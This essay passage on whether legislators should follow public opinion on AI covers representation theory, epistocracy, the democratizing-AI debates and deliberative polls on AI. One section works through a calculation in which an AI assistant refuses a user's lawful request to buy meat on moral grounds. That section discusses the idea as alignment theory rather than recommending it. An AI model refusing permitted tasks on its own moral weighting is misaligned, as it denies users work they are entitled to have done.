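A delegate needs instructions, but Dana's constituents have given her only a general direction and no view on this bill. The best she can do is ask whether the bill would slow AI down. If it would, even a little, a delegate should probably vote for it. She could justify voting against it if she had good evidence that it wouldn't work, but not because she believes AI should move faster. Either way, she would have to tell voters how she interpreted their wishes.

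Burke made the most famous case for trustees in his 1774 *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, just after the city elected him to Parliament. Another politician had told the voters they should be able to give their representatives binding instructions. Burke agreed that their wishes should have "great weight" and that he should put their interests before his own. But he said that a representative who sacrifices his judgment to voters' opinions betrays them.

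Burke pointed out that voters who give binding instructions have made up their minds before hearing the debate, which might take place 300 miles away. He also thought a member of Parliament should serve the whole nation, even when one city had formed a "hasty opinion" that would harm everyone else. Dana's constituents could watch the debate online, though most won't. Burke's point about the nation probably matters more for AI, because a catastrophe or a new cure would also affect people outside her district.

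On Burke's view, Dana may vote against the bill if she has seriously considered her constituents' wishes and still thinks it would do harm or achieve nothing. She owes them a frank explanation. Burke conceded that if government were a matter of will, the voters' will should prevail, but he thought lawmaking was a matter of reason. Lawmaking on AI seems to involve both. Dana can use her own judgment to decide whether the loophole is real, but how much risk to accept for faster progress depends partly on values, and Burke's argument gives her little reason to put her values ahead of the voters'.

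A trustee's judgment also has to be good enough to rely on. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results of the survey in which most local officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of officials who expected AI's long-term impact to be negative rose from 35% to 55%, and support for regulating AI among Republican officials rose from 43% to 68%.

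ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so the officials may have been reacting to the same news as everyone else. Changing their minds was reasonable, though officials whose views can shift so far in a year should be cautious about overruling voters. But most of the surveyed officials didn't expect to make decisions about AI soon, and a member of Congress who has sat through months of hearings may know much more than they do.

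Burke went against the wishes of his constituents in Bristol, and by 1780 they were so unhappy that he withdrew from the election. His patron, Lord Rockingham, then gave him a safe seat, so Bristol's voters couldn't remove him from Parliament.

### When a representative needs a reason

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin thought each side was partly right. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), she argued that representatives must act in their constituents' interests but remain responsive to their wishes. Constituents don't need a view on every bill, but when they have one, their representative should follow it unless there is a good reason, based on the constituents' interests, not to.

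The loophole could be a good reason for Dana to vote no, but only if it makes the bill worse than no bill. It is not enough that her constituents can't describe the bill, because they can want AI to slow down without knowing how Congress might do it. If she votes no, she should tell them that she knows what they want, and explain why this bill wouldn't achieve it and what she would support instead.

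However, people who can't describe the bill will struggle to check her explanation. Almost every bill has flaws, so a legislator who wants to vote no can usually find one. Dana could show she was sincere by proposing an amendment to close the loophole and voting for the bill if the amendment passed. Pitkin also thought representatives should not be persistently in conflict with the people they represent. If Dana finds a new flaw in every bill that would slow AI down, her constituents can reasonably stop believing her, even if they know little about AI.

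According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Jane Mansbridge distinguishes two ways for representatives to account for what they do. They can simply give their reasons, as the Supreme Court does when it publishes an opinion, or they and their constituents can question each other. Dana would learn more from a conversation. At a town meeting, she might discover that many people who want AI to "slow down" are thinking of data centres or lost jobs, which the bill wouldn't affect.

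### The next election

The economist Joseph Schumpeter expected much less of both voters and politicians. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), he described democracy as a competition for votes, in which people choose who will govern and then let them govern. He objected to voters bombarding their representatives with letters and telegrams. On this view, Dana owes nobody an explanation for voting against the bill, though her constituents can vote for someone else at the next election.

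That restrains her only if voters notice the vote and care about it. In October 2026, Navigator Research asked Americans to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. Of those surveyed, 21% chose AI, about as many as chose crime or taxes, but 61% chose inflation and the cost of living, 44% jobs and the economy, and 41% healthcare. Dana could probably vote against her constituents' wishes on AI and keep her seat.

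She might be less confident about the next election. AI's share had risen from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026 and 16% in September, and it grew more over the year than any other issue's. Some of that growth may not last, since it came during a summer of alarming incidents and an election campaign.

In 2003, Mansbridge coined the term "anticipatory representation" for politicians' attempts to predict what voters will reward at the next election. This is one way of responding to latent opinion. Dana would have to guess how people will judge her vote once they know more about AI or have felt its effects. If she has good reason to think they will come to agree with her, she can vote against safety tests. She would also have a strong motive to explain herself, because what she tells voters now may affect what they think later. But she may guess wrong, and an AI disaster a month before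 the election could make even a well-reasoned vote look terrible.

AI's low ranking among voters' concerns is also a reason not to give the polls much weight. If most of her constituents are worried about paying their rent, Dana would be neglecting them by spending months on AI. That is a fair argument for limiting the time she spends on AI, but a weaker one for discounting the polls when she votes. Once the bill reaches the floor, voting yes takes no longer than voting no, and caring more about rent doesn't mean people want the opposite policy on AI.

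The ranking may also understate how much people care. Someone who fears losing a job to AI might choose "jobs and the economy" but not AI. And when most voters pay little attention to an issue, the people who contact legislators about it are mostly company lobbyists and committed campaigners. A poll may then be Dana's only way to hear from anyone else.

### Politicians who shape the opinions they follow

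Politicians also influence what voters want, which makes it harder to say what following voters' wishes would mean. Democracy Paradox's *Lisa Disch on Representation, Constituencies, and Political Leadership* (2022) is an interview with a political scientist who also sat on the city council in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Disch argues that only a fraction of the public knows enough about policy details to tell representatives exactly what to do. Politicians and campaigners offer slogans such as "Medicare for All", which show people what they are fighting over and give them a reason to vote. She says few Americans in the 1970s worried about lead in gasoline until leaders raised the subject and persuaded people to pay more for unleaded.

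Disch uses the term "constituency paradox" for our expectation that representatives will both follow their constituents' wishes and change them. If Disch is right, some of Dana's voters may want AI to slow down because politicians told them it should. That doesn't make them wrong, just as it didn't make people wrong about lead. But if Dana helped shape her voters' views, she can't claim that she is only following them. She could vote against the bill and try to persuade people to support a better one, as long as she does so honestly.

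A politician who can create public opinion and then claim to obey it might seem to answer to nobody. *Constituency Deliberation* (2015) describes how theorists of deliberative democracy try to avoid this problem by distinguishing representatives who educate their constituents from those who don't. Disch also sets a limit, saying that American and British leaders manipulated the public before the Iraq war by pretending to investigate whether it was necessary when they had already decided to fight. By that standard, Dana would be manipulating her voters if she promised an AI company her vote and then held hearings as if she were still deciding whether the bill was good. But a politician who sincerely believed a misleading slogan would pass Disch's test, so honesty alone doesn't guarantee that voters learn anything true.

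### Whether policy follows majorities at all

Dana's dilemma would matter less if Congress ignored most voters anyway. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, seemed to show that it does. They estimated support among people at different income levels for 1,779 policies proposed from 1981 to 2002, then checked whether the government adopted each one within four years. Bashir (2015), who questions their conclusions, explains that the preferences of average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups each predicted policy when Gilens and Page analyzed them separately. When they analyzed all three together, the estimated influence of average citizens fell almost to zero. Even when 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time.

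Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that the data can't show that policy ignores average citizens. The preferences of middle-income and affluent Americans correlated at 0.94, so it is very hard to tell whose wishes politicians followed. Gilens had tried to solve this problem by looking only at proposals on which two income groups' support differed by more than ten percentage points. Enns shows that this can produce Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within each of two groups disappears in the combined data.

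The following invented figures show how. Each row describes the same number of bills.

| Who likes the bills more | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The affluent | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| The affluent | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| The poor | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| The poor | 70% | 50% | 30% |

Bills with more support from the poor are more likely to pass, both among the bills that the affluent like more and among those that the poor like more. But if someone combines all four rows, 30% of bills pass whether 30%, 50% or 70% of the poor support them, so the poor seem to have no influence. The affluent seem to have a lot, because the share of bills that pass rises from 20% to 40% as their support rises from 30% to 70%.

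These figures fit equally well whether legislators follow only the affluent, or give both groups the same weight while the bills that the affluent prefer have a ten-point advantage for another reason, such as help from business lobbyists. Enns accepts that the real data can't show which income group politicians respond to. When he treated the public as a single group, proposals with more support were more likely to become law, even after he accounted for the positions of interest groups. Business groups seemed to matter about as much as the public.

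The statistician Andrew Gelman doubts that this changes the political conclusion much. In *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires…"?* (2026), he points out that bills the affluent prefer still pass more often. He and Enns agree that the data don't cover the very rich. The "affluent" families in the study were at the 90th percentile of income, just over $155,000 in 2022, which is about what two Californian schoolteachers might earn together. The study therefore can't measure how much influence the owner of an AI company has.

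Income groups may not disagree often enough for unequal influence to affect most policies. Washington Monthly's *To influence policy you have to be more than rich* (2016) cites a finding by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien that rich and middle-income Americans agree more than 90% of the time, and that the rich win only slightly more often when the two groups disagree. But Gilens (2015) argues in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that ordinary people may get what they want only because the affluent want it too. This could happen with AI, since college graduates are at least as likely as other Americans to want stricter rules. A law that pleases the majority therefore wouldn't prove that the majority had much power.

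Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels are more pessimistic about voters. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), they argue that most people take their policy views from the party or social group they identify with, and that they often punish governments for bad luck. Their best-known example is from 1916, when President Woodrow Wilson seemed to lose votes in New Jersey's beach towns after a series of shark attacks. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall later examined shark attacks across American history and found little evidence that they affect presidential elections. Their finding weakens the example but doesn't refute the argument that people take their views from parties. If Achen and Bartels are right about that, many of Dana's voters might change their minds about AI once her party takes a clear position.

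### Why politicians might lag behind the polls

Some advocates think politicians will catch up with the public on AI. The Center for AI Policy's *When Polling Is Ahead of Politicians* (2024), from a group that campaigned for AI safety laws, compares AI to marijuana legalisation, term limits and universal health insurance, all of which had majority support long before politicians began to draft laws. These examples aren't very encouraging, because they show that politicians can lag behind a majority for decades. Many states have legalised marijuana, but Congress has passed neither term limits for its own members nor universal health insurance.

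Many voters already think Congress is out of step with them. In the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in Colorado's Battleground District?* (2026), residents of one closely contested district estimated that federal officials make the decision a majority would make only 32% of the time. This estimate reflects how residents see Congress and could be far too low.

Officials' own opinions may not be the main obstacle, at least in local government. Hatz and colleagues found that 72% of local officials wanted rules to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair, but 58% opposed a universal basic income. Voters in Jain's 2026 poll said they would support one if AI caused widespread problems. The two surveys asked different questions three years apart, but politicians may find it easier to agree with the public about safety than about who should pay when people lose their jobs.

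Some politicians may not know what their constituents want. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron reported in 2018 that American state politicians in both parties thought their constituents were more conservative than they were. In an earlier experiment, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled people in New Mexico about a proposed tax rebate and sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those who received the results were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted.

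A tax rebate is easier to have an opinion about than a rule on training AI models, so a poll about AI might not sway legislators as much. Dana could still learn something useful by polling people in her district on whether they would want the bill to pass even if some companies could get around it, or would rather wait for a stronger bill.

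## Whether political influence should depend on knowledge

If Dana polled her district, a retired engineer who had read the bill and a neighbour who had never heard of it would count equally, as they will at the next election. The political philosopher Jason Brennan thinks this equality is unjust. He argues for epistocracy, in which political power depends on knowledge, and his case is the strongest argument of principle for discounting uninformed opinion.

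### The jury and the electorate

*The Right to a Competent Electorate* (Brennan 2011) begins with three juries. One ignores the trial and convicts, another convicts because of a conspiracy theory, and a third convicts because the defendant is Muslim. Brennan argues that enforcing any of these verdicts would be unjust, even if the verdict happened to be correct. Similarly, a doctor who picked a drug by reading patterns in alphabet soup would wrong the patient even if the drug worked.

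Brennan draws a "competence principle" from such cases, which holds that it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects significantly, if the people who decide to do so are incompetent or decide incompetently. Government decisions can do all of these things, and people can't simply opt out of them, so the principle applies to police officers, judges and ministers. Brennan extends it to voters because they choose who holds power.

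The last premise is that many voters are ignorant, irrational or morally unreasonable. According to Princeton University Press's summary of Brennan's 2016 book *Against Democracy*, citizens have a right to competent government, and democracy too often fails to provide it. Brennan concludes that people should have to show some competence before they may vote.

The premise about serious harm fits AI well, since nobody could opt out of a catastrophe. The inference from juries to voters is weaker. A jury's verdict sends someone to prison, whereas Dana's constituents choose between a few candidates, and the winner votes on bills after months of hearings. Choosing a decent representative takes less knowledge than writing an AI law. *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* argues that voters could easily be competent enough if parties did their own job well, though that may be a lot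 to ask of parties.

The same work points out that restricting the vote can't guarantee a competent decision, because people who pass a test may still vote carelessly. But Brennan claims only that the results would probably be better, and admits that nobody knows this for sure.

Even if Brennan is right about voting, his argument has little bearing on polls, because a poll doesn't force anyone to do anything. At most, his argument is a reason for legislators not to let polls settle technical details, but they could still use polls to learn how much risk people will accept.

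Brennan also defends the competence principle by arguing that it is wrong to expose people to undue risk. By that reasoning, AI executives should have to show they are competent to decide how much risk everyone else will bear, even though their companies don't use force.

### Who writes the test

The philosopher David Estlund accepts in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that some people know more about politics than others, but denies that this entitles them to rule. His reply to experts who claim that right is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Econlib (2011) reports that Estlund calls inferring a right to rule from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy", and that Brennan agrees superior knowledge isn't a sufficient reason to hold power over others.

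Brennan can agree because the competence principle, as the Oxford Uehiro Centre explains, only disqualifies people from authority and doesn't entitle anyone to it. But if a test takes the vote from half the public, the other half gains authority over them, and that authority needs some justification. Brennan points out that democracies already exclude children, but children can vote once they grow up, while an adult who kept failing the test might never get a vote.

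Estlund also thinks that political power must be justifiable to every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people can object to any test of political knowledge. They could easily object to a test about AI. Most of the AI experts in Field's survey knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence. A safety researcher might consider the idea essential and an engineer might consider it speculation, so whoever wrote the test would decide which of them was competent to vote on AI.

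A test could also unintentionally favour one group's interests. Suppose half the public is rich and half is poor, and 40% of the rich and 70% of the poor want to delay advanced AI, so 55% of the public wants a delay. Now suppose that 80% of those who pass a test are rich, and that within each group, people who pass are as likely to want a delay as people who fail. Only 46% of those who pass want a delay (0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 70), because the rich are overrepresented among them.

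These figures are invented, but Lundgren and Tallberg found a weaker preference for safety among highly educated, high-income professionals. In *Against Democracy*, Brennan discusses a way around the problem. Everyone would vote and take a quiz, and statisticians would estimate what the whole public would want if it were well informed, adjusting for differences such as income. In the example, that would restore the 55%, though someone would still have to write the quiz.

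Brennan concedes that restricted voting seems to fail Estlund's requirement, but defends it as the lesser injustice. The two injustices are hard to compare, and his argument gives little reason to take away votes while nobody knows whether restricting the vote would lead to better results.

### Whether a mixed group can beat the experts

The political theorist Hélène Landemore disputes that the most knowledgeable people would make the best decisions. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), she draws on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed that a varied group of problem-solvers can outperform a group made up of the best individual performers. The best individuals tend to think alike, so they get stuck in the same places.

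Imagine that a new AI system for hospitals has ten flaws. Two engineers each spot the same seven. A nurse spots only four, but these include the three that the engineers missed. One engineer and the nurse would therefore find all ten flaws, three more than the two engineers find together.

This works only if the problem is too hard for any one person to solve reliably, each member has something relevant to add, and the members agree on what counts as an improvement when they see one. In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticised Hong and Page's theorem, arguing that its assumptions come close to guaranteeing its conclusion.

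The Cumbrian farmers who saw what was wrong with the scientists' sheep experiment seem to have met the conditions. Most members of the public would not meet them if asked to find a flaw in a model's training code. Ana and Ben, who disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be, fail the last condition because each would consider the other's solution worse. Poll respondents can't correct one another because they never meet.

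A second argument for large groups doesn't require their members to discuss the question. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, showed that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows. If 101 people are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but this falls to about 2% if each person is right only 40% of the time.

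Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, note that real voters almost never meet these conditions, though weaker versions exist. The theorem can also apply to a vote among experts. It assumes that the question has a correct answer, which a question about values may not have.

### A claim that doesn't depend on skill

People may be entitled to a say in a decision even if their input doesn't improve it. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, base this entitlement on how people ought to treat each other. They draw on the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who held that people are dominated when others set the conditions of their lives and they have no control in return. On this view, a company wrongs people when it imposes a risk on millions of them without giving them any influence,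 even if its engineers judged the risk correctly.

They also cite evidence that people value having a say for its own sake. In a 2019 experiment by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, groups used an algorithm to divide up goods. Explaining the algorithm's rules didn't make people think it fairer. Letting them discuss and change the results did, although 80% of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman admit that people may have discovered that the original division was the best available. People can also feel fairly treated when they aren't, and a company could exploit this by holding meetings that it had no intention of acting on.

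Brennan doubts that the vote offers much protection from domination. He compares it, in an essay published by Zeringue (2016), to a random lottery ticket as protection against dire poverty. The comparison is about right for a single vote, but when millions of people are all denied the vote, they lose much more. The gains that Black and poor white southerners made after the Voting Rights Act suggest that politicians treat a group differently once it can vote.

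Brennan also replies that a vote gives people power over others as well as themselves. This limits the argument from equality, because the people a majority outvotes have the same claim to a say. Wielinga and Buijsman are themselves wary of majority voting, because it can ignore the people a system affects most. Their argument supports giving truck drivers a real voice in rules on self-driving trucks, but not adopting every policy that 64% of adults favor in a poll.

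Sean Donahue has a different objection to epistocracy. As Stone summarises it in *Paper: 'AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy'*, rule by the knowledgeable would deny peoples the chance of collective moral achievement. A country that abolished an injustice because experts ordered it to would have less to be proud of. That is a real loss, but avoiding it is probably not worth a much greater risk of catastrophe.

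### The case against "democratizing AI"

Technology companies often use "democratizing AI" to mean giving more people access to it. *Democratising AI* (2023), by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, distinguishes four meanings: wider use, wider participation in development, shared profits and democratic governance. It prioritizes governance, because the public might reasonably decide to restrict access to a dangerous model.

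In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. Most of his five objections are not about ignorance.

1. The demand rests on weak grounds. Participation is expensive and can lead to worse-informed decisions, so it needs a justification, such as the presence of coercion or pervasive effects on people's lives. Himmelreich argues that AI itself supplies neither. A court that uses an algorithm to help set bail was already coercing people.
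2. It is redundant, because existing institutions already govern much of what AI does.
3. It takes resources, which leads to injustice. The most marginalised people have the least time and money for meetings, so others gain influence at their expense.
4. It is morally short-sighted. Popular participation overlooks some problems and creates others.
5. It is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompt it. A majority can approve of a biased hiring algorithm.

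Himmelreich wants to democratize AI by making the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. For example, an agency might have to publish its reasons for approving a model and answer for them to elected legislators.

Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, dispute the first objection. They say AI coerces people in a broad sense, because nobody in a modern society can opt out of the banks, hospitals and courts that use it, but by that standard electricity is coercive too. They are more convincing about pervasive effects, which they say come from the technology and society together. A system that could kill people who have never used it would surely have a pervasive effect.

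They accept that participation is a burden, and want representative groups to take part instead of everyone. But they think the burden is justified only if participants gain real power, including the power to refuse a system altogether. Many consultations don't give participants that power. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) argues that American public agencies have become very good at recording what communities say about AI without letting it constrain the agencies.

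Wielinga and Buijsman use an example to answer the objection that public participation is redundant. A law requiring watermarks on AI-generated text doesn't mean the public has agreed to let companies replace translators with AI. However, legislators sometimes leave a decision to companies on purpose, so a gap in the law isn't always a failure of democracy. To reduce the burden on participants, Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying them and involving them more in governance than in the laborious work of design. They also expect participation to reduce injustice if it represents oppressed groups effectively. This is plausible, but they offer little evidence for it.

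### Who decides what an AI may refuse to do

Steingrüber and Baum apply the dispute to AI alignment, the task of making AI systems behave as they should. They ask whether experts in ethics or the people a system affects should decide how it ought to behave.

One argument for counting public opinion is that people know their own interests best. Steingrüber and Baum reply that people sometimes seem to vote against those interests, and that experts might avoid bias in other ways. A stronger argument is that people reasonably disagree about ethics, and if nobody can prove that an AI's rules are right, perhaps only the consent of the people subject to them can make them legitimate.

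Steingrüber and Baum think an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat could be coercive if everyone had to shop through it, but not if users could easily switch to another or go to the shop themselves. Competition between differently aligned systems might therefore protect people's freedom without a vote. But it wouldn't protect them from a catastrophe, because people can't escape a dangerous model by using a different one. The case for public control is stronger for such dangers than for an assistant's refusal to buy meat.

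Experts might also be able to handle moral disagreement fairly by weighting each moral view by how likely it is to be right. Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to buy meat, and there is a 70% chance that buying it is mildly good (+1) and a 30% chance that it is seriously wrong (−5). The weighted total is 0.7 − 1.5 = −0.8, so the assistant should refuse. If the chances are 90% and 10%, the total is 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4, so it should buy the meat. The method is reliable only if the probabilities are accurate, and people will dispute those too.

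Democratic procedures have a similar problem. Someone must first decide who votes and how, and people can reasonably reject those rules too. If an AI follows only rules that everyone accepts, there may be too few rules to control it. Steingrüber and Baum suggest combining expert judgment with public input and preventing any one AI from becoming a monopoly.

### Votes, polls and institutions

Someone who thinks the public knows too little about AI might conclude that uninformed people should have less formal power, that polls should have less informal influence, or that decisions should stay with accountable institutions. Brennan argues for the first, and Himmelreich proposes a version of the third.

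Letting accountable specialists make technical decisions doesn't require giving less knowledgeable people less of a vote. In American aviation, specialists set the safety limits, but elected legislators can change the law those specialists work under, and adults who know nothing about aviation have an equal vote in electing the legislators.

| Arrangement | Equal votes for the uninformed | Influence of polls | Accountable institutions decide |
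|---|---|---|---|
| Dana uses her own judgment and faces re-election | Yes | Low | Yes |
| Dana follows the polls and faces re-election | Yes | High | Yes |
| Only people who pass a test may vote | No | Low or high | Accountable only to those who pass |
| AI companies decide alone | Yes, but not on this decision | Low | No |

Taking the vote away from uninformed people would make institutions less accountable, because those people could no longer help vote officials out of office. So anyone who wants accountable institutions to keep making decisions has a reason to oppose epistocracy.

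Several writers who favour democratic control prefer institutions to mass participation. *Power to the People?* (2022) says that democratic institutions and laws are better placed than participation to settle some matters. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* proposes indirect democratic oversight because wide participation could be costly and burden citizens.

The case for leaving decisions to institutions is weaker when those institutions aren't in charge. In *How to really democratize AI*, Annette Zimmermann argues that many officials let technology companies make the decisions because only the companies seem to have the expertise. Zimmermann grants that democracies often decide badly, but thinks control by corporate boards is worse. Public bodies can escape scrutiny as well. Wielinga and Buijsman cite research finding that civil servants in Dutch municipalities often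 developed algorithms that affected residents, though elected politicians had made no policy decision about them. In those cases, even voters who understood algorithms had no policy decision to judge at the next election.

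## What people conclude about AI after learning and discussion

Brennan's idea of giving everyone a quiz and calculating what an informed public would want draws on a method political scientists have used since the 1990s. Another method is to teach a sample of the public about a subject, let them discuss it, and ask for their opinions again. Either could show whether people would still worry about AI if they were well educated about it, though both can go wrong.

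### Calculating what an informed public would think

In 1996, Larry Bartels, who later wrote *Democracy for Realists* with Achen, applied the first method to American presidential elections. He estimated how knowledge was related to voting among people with similar backgrounds, then predicted how everyone would have voted if they had all known as much as the best-informed. By his estimate, incumbent presidents did almost five percentage points better than they would have with fully informed voters. Althaus later applied the method to policy opinions and found that the majority would sometimes change sides.

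The researcher records each respondent's opinion, score on a knowledge quiz, and traits such as age, income and occupation. A statistical model then estimates how opinion varies with knowledge, allowing that relationship to differ between demographic groups. Finally, the researcher sets everyone's knowledge to a high level in the model, leaves their other traits unchanged, and averages the predicted opinions.

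Here is an invented example with only two groups:

| Group | Share of the public | Share of the group who know a lot | Want AI to slow down: know little | Want AI to slow down: know a lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual workers | 60% | 20% | 70% | 60% |
| Professionals | 40% | 50% | 44% | 40% |

An ordinary poll would find that about 58% of this public wants AI to slow down. Among people who know a lot about AI, the figure is just under 48%, but most of them are professionals, so they don't represent everyone. The statistical method corrects for this by weighting manual workers according to their share of the public. It predicts that if everyone knew a lot about AI, 52% would want it to slow down (0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40), which is still a majority but smaller than the poll's.

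That prediction could still be wrong if knowledge is correlated with something that affects opinion and that the researcher didn't measure. Suppose 50% of manual workers who love gadgets want AI to slow down, compared with 75% of other manual workers, and that knowledge makes no difference in either group. If gadget lovers are 20% of the workers who know little about AI and 60% of those who know a lot, support for slowing down will be 70% among those who know little and 60% among those who know a lot, as in the table. The model would predict that teaching all the workers about AI would cut their support from 68% to 60%. But the teaching would change nobody's mind, because it wouldn't make more of them love gadgets.

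Researchers often measure general political knowledge, but Gilens pointed out in 2001 that someone who knows which party controls the Senate may not know the facts that matter for a particular policy. In experiments, he told randomly chosen respondents a relevant fact, such as how little of the federal budget goes to foreign aid, and found that this could change their opinions. The effect was greatest among people who already knew a lot about politics.

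Gilens's respondents were assigned at random to learn the fact or not, so unmeasured traits couldn't explain the difference. But learning one fact doesn't make someone well informed, and the respondents couldn't ask an expert about it or hear how other people saw it.

### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to give people that chance. The idea dates to the late 1980s, and the first such poll was held in Britain in 1994 (Colorado Politics, 2026). Fishkin now directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which has run more than 150 of them (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, *DeliberationBench*, 2026).

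In October 2023, for example, the lab ran a poll on AI with Meta. YouGov first surveyed 4,082 Americans and asked whether they would join an online discussion about chatbots (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*). Of the 1,357 who were interested, it assigned 968 to the discussion and 389 to a control group that would only answer surveys.

Participants received briefing materials, checked by an advisory committee, that gave arguments for and against 38 proposals. They spent a weekend alternating between small-group video discussions and sessions with competing experts. Software managed the discussions and prompted quiet members to speak. The groups agreed on questions for the experts, so participants had some control over what they learned. Afterwards they answered the survey again.

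The control group shows how much opinion would have changed without the event. If support for a rule rises by ten points among participants and by four among the controls, perhaps because of something in the news, the event probably accounts for about six of the participants' ten points.

This comparison is imperfect because people who joined a weekend discussion may differ from those who only had to complete a survey, even though everyone in both groups had said they were interested. Only 41% of the Americans invited to the discussion took part and finished the second survey, while 61% of the controls finished it. YouGov's panel is also made up of volunteers. Weighting the results by age, sex, education and race helps, but it can't fully correct for an unusual willingness to spend two days discussing chatbots.

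### More positive about AI

The 2023 forum had 1,545 participants in four countries and 1,108 controls. Meta and Stanford held another in October 2024, on AI agents, which can carry out tasks for their users. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) puts the numbers at nearly 900 participants in five countries and 1,033 controls. In November 2025, 319 Americans discussed AI "wearables", mainly glasses that can record and interpret what the wearer sees. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) compares how many participants in each country thought AI had a positive impact on their lives:

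| Forum | Country | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, 2023 | Brazil | 78% | 82% |
| | Germany | 56% | 61% |
| | Spain | 66% | 75% |
| | United States | 50% | 54% |
| AI agents, 2024 | India | 71% | 83% |
| | Nigeria | 77% | 89% |
| | Saudi Arabia | 76% | 84% |
| | South Africa | 63% | 64% |
| | Turkey | 76% | 88% |
| AI wearables, 2025 | United States | 38% | 47% |

The share rose in all ten samples, though barely in South Africa. These figures compare participants only with their own earlier answers. A deliberative poll by Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues, listed on Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* page, provides better evidence because it had a control group. It asked about using AI in public services, including for parole decisions and finding places for refugees to live. Participants became more supportive of using AI after learning about these uses.

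The view that education would make the public like AI more therefore has some experimental support. But participants also learned about AI's faults. In the 2023 forum, the share who agreed that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose by more than 11 percentage points in both Spain and the United States. Some of the increase in favorable views may also have come from using AI rather than studying it, since the share of American participants who had tried a chatbot rose from about 60% to 71%.

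The American results also show how much opinion can change outside a discussion. Before deliberating, 50% of the 2023 sample thought AI had a positive impact on their lives, compared with 38% of the 2025 sample. Even after their discussion, the 2025 participants were less positive than the 2023 participants had been before theirs. The lab reports a 9.7-point drop between the two after-discussion figures, but its own numbers give 7.2. The comparison is rough because the two forums had different participants and topics.

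### What happened to support for rules

The wearables forum has the clearest before-and-after figures on rules. Participants rated each statement from 0 to 10. The last column shows whether the average rating changed by more than chance would easily explain.

| Statement about AI glasses | Support before | Support after | Clear change in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| There should be no rules on using them in public | 36% | 24% | Down |
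| There should be no rules at work or school | 27% | 17% | Down |
| There should be no rules in private | 47% | 45% | None |
| Governments should decide how people use them in public | 32% | 39% | None |
| People should decide for themselves in public | 59% | 68% | None |
| Workplaces and schools should decide about use there | 63% | 80% | Up |
| They should record only when the wearer tells them to | 73% | 86% | Up |

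In this case, learning increased support for having some rules in places that people share, and made little difference to views about the home. Opposition to having no rules in public rose from 48% to 65%. Support for having no rules fell by almost 12 points, so the rise in opposition didn't come only from undecided people making up their minds.

Support for letting governments decide about public use of AI rose by seven points, but the share with no opinion fell by about the same amount, and opposition hardly changed. Many participants distrusted the government's motives and competence, or doubted that anyone could enforce the rules.

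At least 32% of participants both wanted people to decide for themselves in public and opposed having no rules there (67.9 + 64.5 − 100). They may have meant that wearers should use their own judgment within limits. Some said people who misuse the glasses should be held responsible, which fits that reading. A pollster who asked only about government regulation, or only about personal choice, would have missed this combination of views.

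The same participants became more positive about AI and less willing to leave its use without rules. This suggests that people can want AI regulated without disliking it. A person who learns what the glasses can do may find more uses for them and also see more reason to keep them out of an exam.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab compared participants with a control group only before the event, when the two groups had similar views on most proposals. The control group also took a second survey, but the published comparison leaves it out, so something other than the event may have caused some of the change in participants' views. Still, news about smart glasses alone seems unlikely to have raised opposition to having no rules by 17 points.

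Meta organised the forum and sells AI glasses, so it had an interest in the result. A fifth of participants agreed that the discussion software sometimes tried to influence their group's opinions. But support for having no rules did not go up, as it should have if Meta's influence had pushed people towards lighter regulation.

Participants also learned less than the word "informed" suggests. They understood the terms and arguments better, but most still didn't know much about how the systems work. The share who could identify an accurate description of frontier AI rose from 51% to 79%, and the share who knew what an AI "hallucination" was rose from 38% to 55%. But only 13% could say what kind of data language models use, about the same as before.

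### Agents, automated decisions and a Swiss assembly

A forum on AI agents in the same month had 503 participants in India and the United States. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), they supported using agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks but were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to those uses if the agent had to get the user's approval before finalising anything. The forum's sponsors included Meta, Microsoft and PayPal. Several outside groups checked the briefing materials for balance, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns on digital rights, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*.

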